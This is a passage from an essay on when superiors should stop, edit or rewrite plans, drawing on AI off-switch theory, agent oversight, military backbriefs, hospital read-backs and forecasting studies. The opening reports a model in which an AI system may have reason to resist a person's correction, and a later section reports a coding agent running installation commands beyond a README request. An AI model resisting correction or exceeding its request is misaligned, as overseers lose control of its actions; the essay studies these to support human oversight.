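Here *s* measures how much more likely the person is to approve an action as its true value rises, and *c* is the chance that she overrules what the system would otherwise have done. The first part is large when the system is unsure and her decisions respond to the facts. The second is how much value would be lost if her corrections were random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer him an off switch.

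Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't propose anything useful. Overconfidence is still the greater danger for oversight. Even a system with a perfectly accurate model of what a person wants may lack information she has, such as that a bridge ahead is closed.

Economic models of delegation assume that superiors and subordinates want different things, but in both of these results the system shares the person's aims and may still have reason to resist her. Neither result describes how today's coding agents decide. If Xu and Wu are right, those agents follow instructions because developers trained them to rank the sources of instructions, and they don't estimate whether the person is likely to be wrong.

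### Rare, severe failures

Most of the evidence against overriding AI systems concerns average accuracy or profit. The best reply is that a right to intervene can be worth keeping even if the average edit does harm, because intervening may prevent a rare disaster.

Suppose a company's AI agent writes 1,000 plans a year. A manager edits 200 of them, and each edit costs the company £50 on average. One plan in 1,000 would delete the customer records, costing £100,000, and the manager has a 40 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it. She also stops five sound plans by mistake, which costs £400 each time.

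| What the manager may do | Loss from edits | Loss from mistaken stops | Average saving from prevented disasters | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Stop plans and edit them | £10,000 | £2,000 | £40,000 | £28,000 |
| Stop plans only | £0 | £2,000 | £40,000 | £38,000 |

A year-long trial would probably miss the benefit, because it would have only a 33 per cent chance of including even one disaster she prevented. It would also record about 200 edits that did harm on average. An analyst who saw only those edits might recommend taking away all her powers.

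Anyone can use this argument to justify any amount of interference by imagining a large enough disaster, so the company needs evidence of how often disastrous plans occur and how often reviewers catch them. If the manager noticed fewer than 12 per cent of them, letting her both stop and edit plans would lose money. Humans also don't always do better when the potential harm is severe. When Angelova and colleagues gave more weight to the more harmful kinds of misconduct, most bail judges still did worse than the algorithm.

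In this example, the saving comes entirely from her right to stop plans. If editing made her read more closely and notice more disastrous plans, the right to edit might also do more good than harm.

### Stopping an action and rewriting a plan

A case that Baumann and colleagues documented in 2026 shows the difference. A user asked a coding agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the original request word for word.

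To stop the agent, the user only had to see that it was doing something outside the request. The user would have had to work out which steps the task required and how they fitted together to rewrite its plan. People can therefore be good at stopping an agent that exceeds its authority even if they are bad at improving its plans.

Stopping an agent works best before it does something irreversible, because pressing stop can't undo a completed deletion. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter control over actions such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company than over drafting one.

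Stopping a plan halfway can also do harm. If an agent is moving customer records to a new system, an interruption may leave them split between the old system and the new one. A person who stops one step but lets the rest continue has revised the plan, whether or not she meant to. For example, Kennedy cancelled the dawn air raid at the Bay of Pigs, but the men it was meant to protect still landed.

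## What can a superior do instead of rewriting the plan?

To rewrite part of a plan well, a superior has to know what is wrong, how to fix it and what else must change as a result. The alternatives require her to know less, but most of them take longer. If she does revise the plan, the best-supported precaution is to write down a reason for each change. In one experiment, this cut needless changes to forecasts by more than half.

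### What each alternative requires her to know

| What the superior does | What she needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| States goals and limits before planning starts | What she wants and what she can't accept | Limits may rule out a good plan |
| Supplies a missing fact | The fact, but not what follows from it | The planner needs time to use it |
| Asks the planner to explain the plan | Her own purpose, well enough to notice a misunderstanding | A meeting, and time to correct what it reveals |
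| Returns the plan with a specific objection | That something is wrong, but not the remedy | Another round of drafting |
| Gets a second, independent plan | How to compare two plans | Twice the planning work |
| Vetoes the plan | That the fallback is better | The good parts go too |
| Rewrites the plan | The fault, the remedy and its effects on the rest | Damage to parts she overlooks |

Suppose a planner schedules an office move for Friday, and his superior knows that the lifts will be out of order that day. She could change the date to Monday, but the removal firm and the computer engineers may be free only on Friday. If she tells him about the lifts instead, he can decide whether to change every booking or hire a hoist.

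Forecasters often have facts of this kind. In *Experts' Stated Behavior*, a survey of 42 forecasters at one company, respondents felt that the software's forecasts missed relevant events. The spare-parts merchants described earlier supplied such facts by changing the demand forecast and letting the software calculate how much to stock.

If a superior has a doubt but no new fact, she can return the plan with a specific objection, such as "I don't see how two engineers can reconnect 200 computers in a weekend." If she only said that the plan feels rushed, her subordinate would have to guess what to change. She also has to allow for the delay. If a redraft would save £10,000 and each day's delay costs £3,000, returning the plan is worth a three-day delay but not a four-day one.

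A superior can avoid rewriting a plan by stating the goals beforehand. She might tell a subordinate who is planning a move that staff must be able to answer customers' calls on Monday morning and that the move may cost at most £40,000. But goals can turn into instructions. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer criticised American officers for statements of intent so long that they were hard to distinguish from the plan.

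A superior can have a second planner draft a plan without seeing the first, then ask about the differences. If one planner allows two days for the computers and the other allows six, she knows to ask about that estimate even if she doesn't know who is right. If both allow two days, they may still share a mistake, especially if the same AI system wrote both drafts. Human planners may also work less hard if they expect her to choose the other plan.

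### The backbrief

Armies that practise mission command need to know whether subordinates have understood the purpose of an order. One method is the backbrief, in which subordinates explain the order to the commander who gave it. According to the US Army guide *Types of Rehearsals*, a commander should use it at least twice:

1. **When the commander gives the order.** Before leaving, subordinates tell him what he wants them to do and why. They identify the tasks he named, any further tasks these imply, and their own role and timing.
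2. **After they have made their own plans.** They tell him how they will carry out the order, ideally at a place overlooking the ground where they will operate.

The checklist *Battalion Commander's Backbrief to Brigade Commander* includes a question about whether the battalion commander agrees with the intelligence officer's analysis of the enemy. If he doesn't, he has to describe what he thinks the enemy will do. The question gives a junior officer permission to disagree, which a request for comments may not.

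The superior doesn't need to know how to improve the plan. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the confirmation brief, a similar meeting, helps her find where her subordinates' plans differ from her own. On the Somme, the corps commanders kept using a map from April after Haig had extended the objectives. If each had explained his plan to Rawlinson, the mismatch would have been hard to miss, although Rawlinson may not have wanted to draw attention to it.

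Backbriefs reveal fewer problems than rehearsals in which people act out the plan, but 38 per cent of the task forces at the army's training centres rehearsed only by backbrief.

Researchers tested how well this process preserves orders in four American battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order, and his four company commanders wrote their own plans and briefed them back to him. The researchers then gave the company commanders two reports of unexpected events. In one, the enemy had blocked their task but they could still achieve its purpose. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next.

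The battalion commanders judged that their subordinates' decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. The researchers thought that six of these weren't real matches. In three, the subordinate had chosen correctly after misreading the situation, and in the other three, the decision differed substantially from what the commander had expected. That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent. Every group did the backbrief, so the exercise can't show whether it helped. But subordinates can evidently explain a plan to their commander's satisfaction and still disagree with him about what to do when it fails. A commander could look for such disagreements by asking questions like "What will you do if the bridge is gone?" during the backbrief.

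### Reading back instructions in hospitals

There is better evidence from medicine for a simpler version, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms it. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), by Joan Barenfanger and colleagues, laboratory staff who telephoned test results asked the listener to repeat them. They found and corrected errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5 per cent).

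Amy Starmer and colleagues studied a broader programme in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). Doctors in nine hospitals learned a standard way of handing over patients that ended with a read-back, in which the receiving doctor summarised what she had heard. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent. The programme also included training and written summaries, so the read-back may account for only part of the improvement.

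People often skip the repetition. In *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, an observational study of trauma teams, most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK". Some also don't know what the method involves. In a survey for *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a study of veterinary training, 30 of 33 respondents said they understood the method, but only four could describe its three stages.

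Repeating an instruction also can't show that it was right. A nurse can perfectly repeat a doctor's order for the wrong dose. In the second backbrief, subordinates have to explain how they will carry out the order, so a commander may discover that his own order won't work.

### Giving reasons and checking results

A superior who still wants to revise plans can adopt rules that discourage careless changes. Goodwin (2000) tested three ways of discouraging people from changing reliable statistical forecasts. Accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for a change, and when the forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. Asking them for the size of the change instead of a new forecast was less successful.

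Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*, report that requiring people to give a reason cut unnecessary and damaging changes from 85 to 35 per cent, and the median error fell from 10.0 to 3.6 per cent. People may have thought harder because they felt accountable, or they may have wanted to avoid the extra writing.

Fildes and Goodwin also asked forecasters, mostly American, whether their companies did anything similar. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, the published survey, covered 149 people. In an earlier version with 120 responses, about 69 per cent said they recorded reasons for adjusting forecasts, but only 53 per cent ever reviewed whether adjustments improved accuracy. Senior managers changed the forecasts of 57 per cent of respondents, sometimes without consulting them.

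Forecasters who recorded their reasons reported barely larger gains than those who didn't (the correlation was 0.09). This may be because nobody read the reasons. When the researchers visited the four companies discussed earlier, they found that some forecasters wrote in shorthand that nobody else could understand, and no company sorted the reasons into categories that people could search later.

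About 69 per cent of the respondents who reviewed their adjustments thought they had improved accuracy by more than five percentage points, and only 4 per cent thought they had made it worse. When Fildes and Goodwin measured the results of adjustments at three manufacturers, the typical gain was between 2.6 and 5 points. These were different forecasters, so the comparison doesn't prove that the respondents exaggerated.

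The fourth company, a retailer, shows why a score has to match the goal. Upward adjustments raised its average error from 32 to 65 per cent. But *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) found that its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called this figure a forecast, so other managers could easily mistake it for expected sales.

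A bad measure can also reward bad forecasts. Software at two of the companies divided the error by the forecast instead of by actual sales. If sales are 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 100 per cent, while a forecast of 200 has an error of 50 per cent. A manager judged this way has a reason to forecast too high.

Companies could also limit the changes people may make. On past data from the three manufacturers, a ban on upward adjustments would have raised the gain in accuracy from 3.6 to more than 20 percentage points. But when Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) prohibited small adjustments in an experiment, reported in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, accuracy suffered. The ban prevented some needless changes, but it also deterred useful ones and encouraged excessively large ones.

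These surveys are old, but *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) found that adjustments were still very common. Reviewing them also takes time. The pharmaceutical company among the four held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

### Letting people make small changes

People may accept a draft they would otherwise reject if they have the right to make small changes to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' rankings on a mathematics test, on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants could use a statistical model or rely on their own judgment, and earned more for accurate predictions. They knew the model was wrong by 17.5 points on average.

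| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose the model: first experiment | Chose the model: second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| Change every prediction by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Change every prediction by up to 5 points | Not tested | 71% |
| Change every prediction by up to 2 points | Not tested | 68% |

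In both experiments, people who could change the model's predictions made smaller errors on average than people who had to use them unchanged or not at all. But this was because fewer of them rejected the model and relied on their own judgment, which was less accurate.

In a third experiment, people's changes did not appear to improve the model's predictions. Some participants had to use the predictions unchanged, some could change each one by up to 10 points, and some could change them freely. Those who had to use the predictions unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them freely. They also did slightly better than those who could make limited changes, though that difference could be due to chance.

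Participants then chose a method for another round. The average error was 17.9 points for those who made limited changes to the model's output, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for those who changed the output freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgment. The difference between limited changes and the model alone was again too small to be reliable.

People are also more willing to use another person's work when they can make small changes to it. In another experiment, letting participants change each prediction by up to 5 points raised the share who chose another participant's predictions from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

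An employer could use this to stop managers from discarding good forecasts, but the participants had no private information. A manager who knows that a major customer has gone bankrupt needs to make a large change. Changes to a plan are also harder to limit than changes to a number, because deleting one line can remove something essential, as with the errands.

### A log of twenty revisions

A superior can keep a log of her changes to find out whether they help. Suppose a planner at a wholesale bakery forecasts how many trays of bread each customer will order next week. His manager changes 20 of the forecasts and writes down her reason each time. When the orders arrive, she subtracts the error in her figure from the error in his. If he was wrong by 8 trays and she was wrong by 3, her change reduced the error by 5 trays.

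| Change | Original | Revision | Reason | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | Looked low | 98 | −5 |
| 2 | 80 | 85 | Looked low | 88 | +5 |
| 3 | 120 | 110 | Weak sales last week | 121 | −10 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | Strong sales last week | 59 | −5 |
| 5 | 200 | 120 | Customer closing a shop | 115 | +80 |
| 6 | 90 | 95 | Looked low | 97 | +5 |
| 7 | 150 | 155 | Strong sales last week | 148 | −5 |
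| 8 | 70 | 65 | Weak sales last week | 71 | −5 |
| 9 | 110 | 120 | Street fair | 124 | +10 |
| 10 | 130 | 125 | Weak sales last week | 122 | +5 |
| 11 | 100 | 160 | Promotion | 150 | +40 |
| 12 | 85 | 90 | Looked low | 83 | −5 |
| 13 | 140 | 150 | Strong sales last week | 139 | −10 |
| 14 | 95 | 90 | Weak sales last week | 96 | −5 |
| 15 | 75 | 80 | Looked low | 82 | +5 |
| 16 | 160 | 150 | Weak sales last week | 163 | −10 |
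| 17 | 105 | 110 | Strong sales last week | 104 | −5 |
| 18 | 180 | 220 | Promotion | 175 | −40 |
| 19 | 115 | 120 | Looked low | 122 | +5 |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | Street fair | 102 | +10 |

The gains add up to 60 trays, an average of 3 per change. But the change for the shop closure gained 80 trays, and the other 19 changes lost 20 in total, or about 1 each. She made 11 of the 20 forecasts worse, and the median gain is −5.

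The gains have a standard deviation of about 23 trays. Dividing this by the square root of 20, the number of gains, gives a standard error of about 5.2 for the average, and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −8 to 14. The interval includes zero, so the manager can't tell from this log whether her changes help in general. If later gains varied as much, she would need about 240 changes to distinguish an average gain of 3 from no gain. These figures are rough because the shop closure accounts for more than half of the variation.

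She can learn more by sorting her changes by reason. The five she made because of news about a closure, a fair or a promotion gained 100 trays. The nine she made in reaction to last week's sales lost 50, and eight of them did harm. She might decide to stop reacting to last week's sales, but she should check that rule against new forecasts, since she would have chosen it after seeing these results.

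The log leaves out the forecasts she approved, so she can't tell from it whether she missed any that needed changing. She could score a random sample of those too. With other kinds of plan, she usually can't score the original, but she can still write down what she expects from a change, such as finishing two days earlier, and check whether that happened.

### When to rewrite directly

Direct revision is still best when a mistake is urgent and the superior can check the correction. *Human factors in resuscitation* describes a simulated emergency with a child in which 9 of 125 drug orders had the wrong dose, and staff caught only five of these errors before giving the drug. A senior doctor who sees a dose ten times too high for the child's weight should correct it at once, because she can check the right dose in a table and a discussion could come too late.

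A superior may also have to revise a plan herself because there isn't time to tell her subordinate what she knows. Suppose a newspaper editor learns at midnight that a politician has died, and the morning paper has an article about him. The writer is asleep and the presses start in ten minutes. She can change the headline and the opening, but she may miss a sentence near the end about the politician's summer plans. If she tells the writer in the morning what she changed and why, he can correct the rest of the online version.
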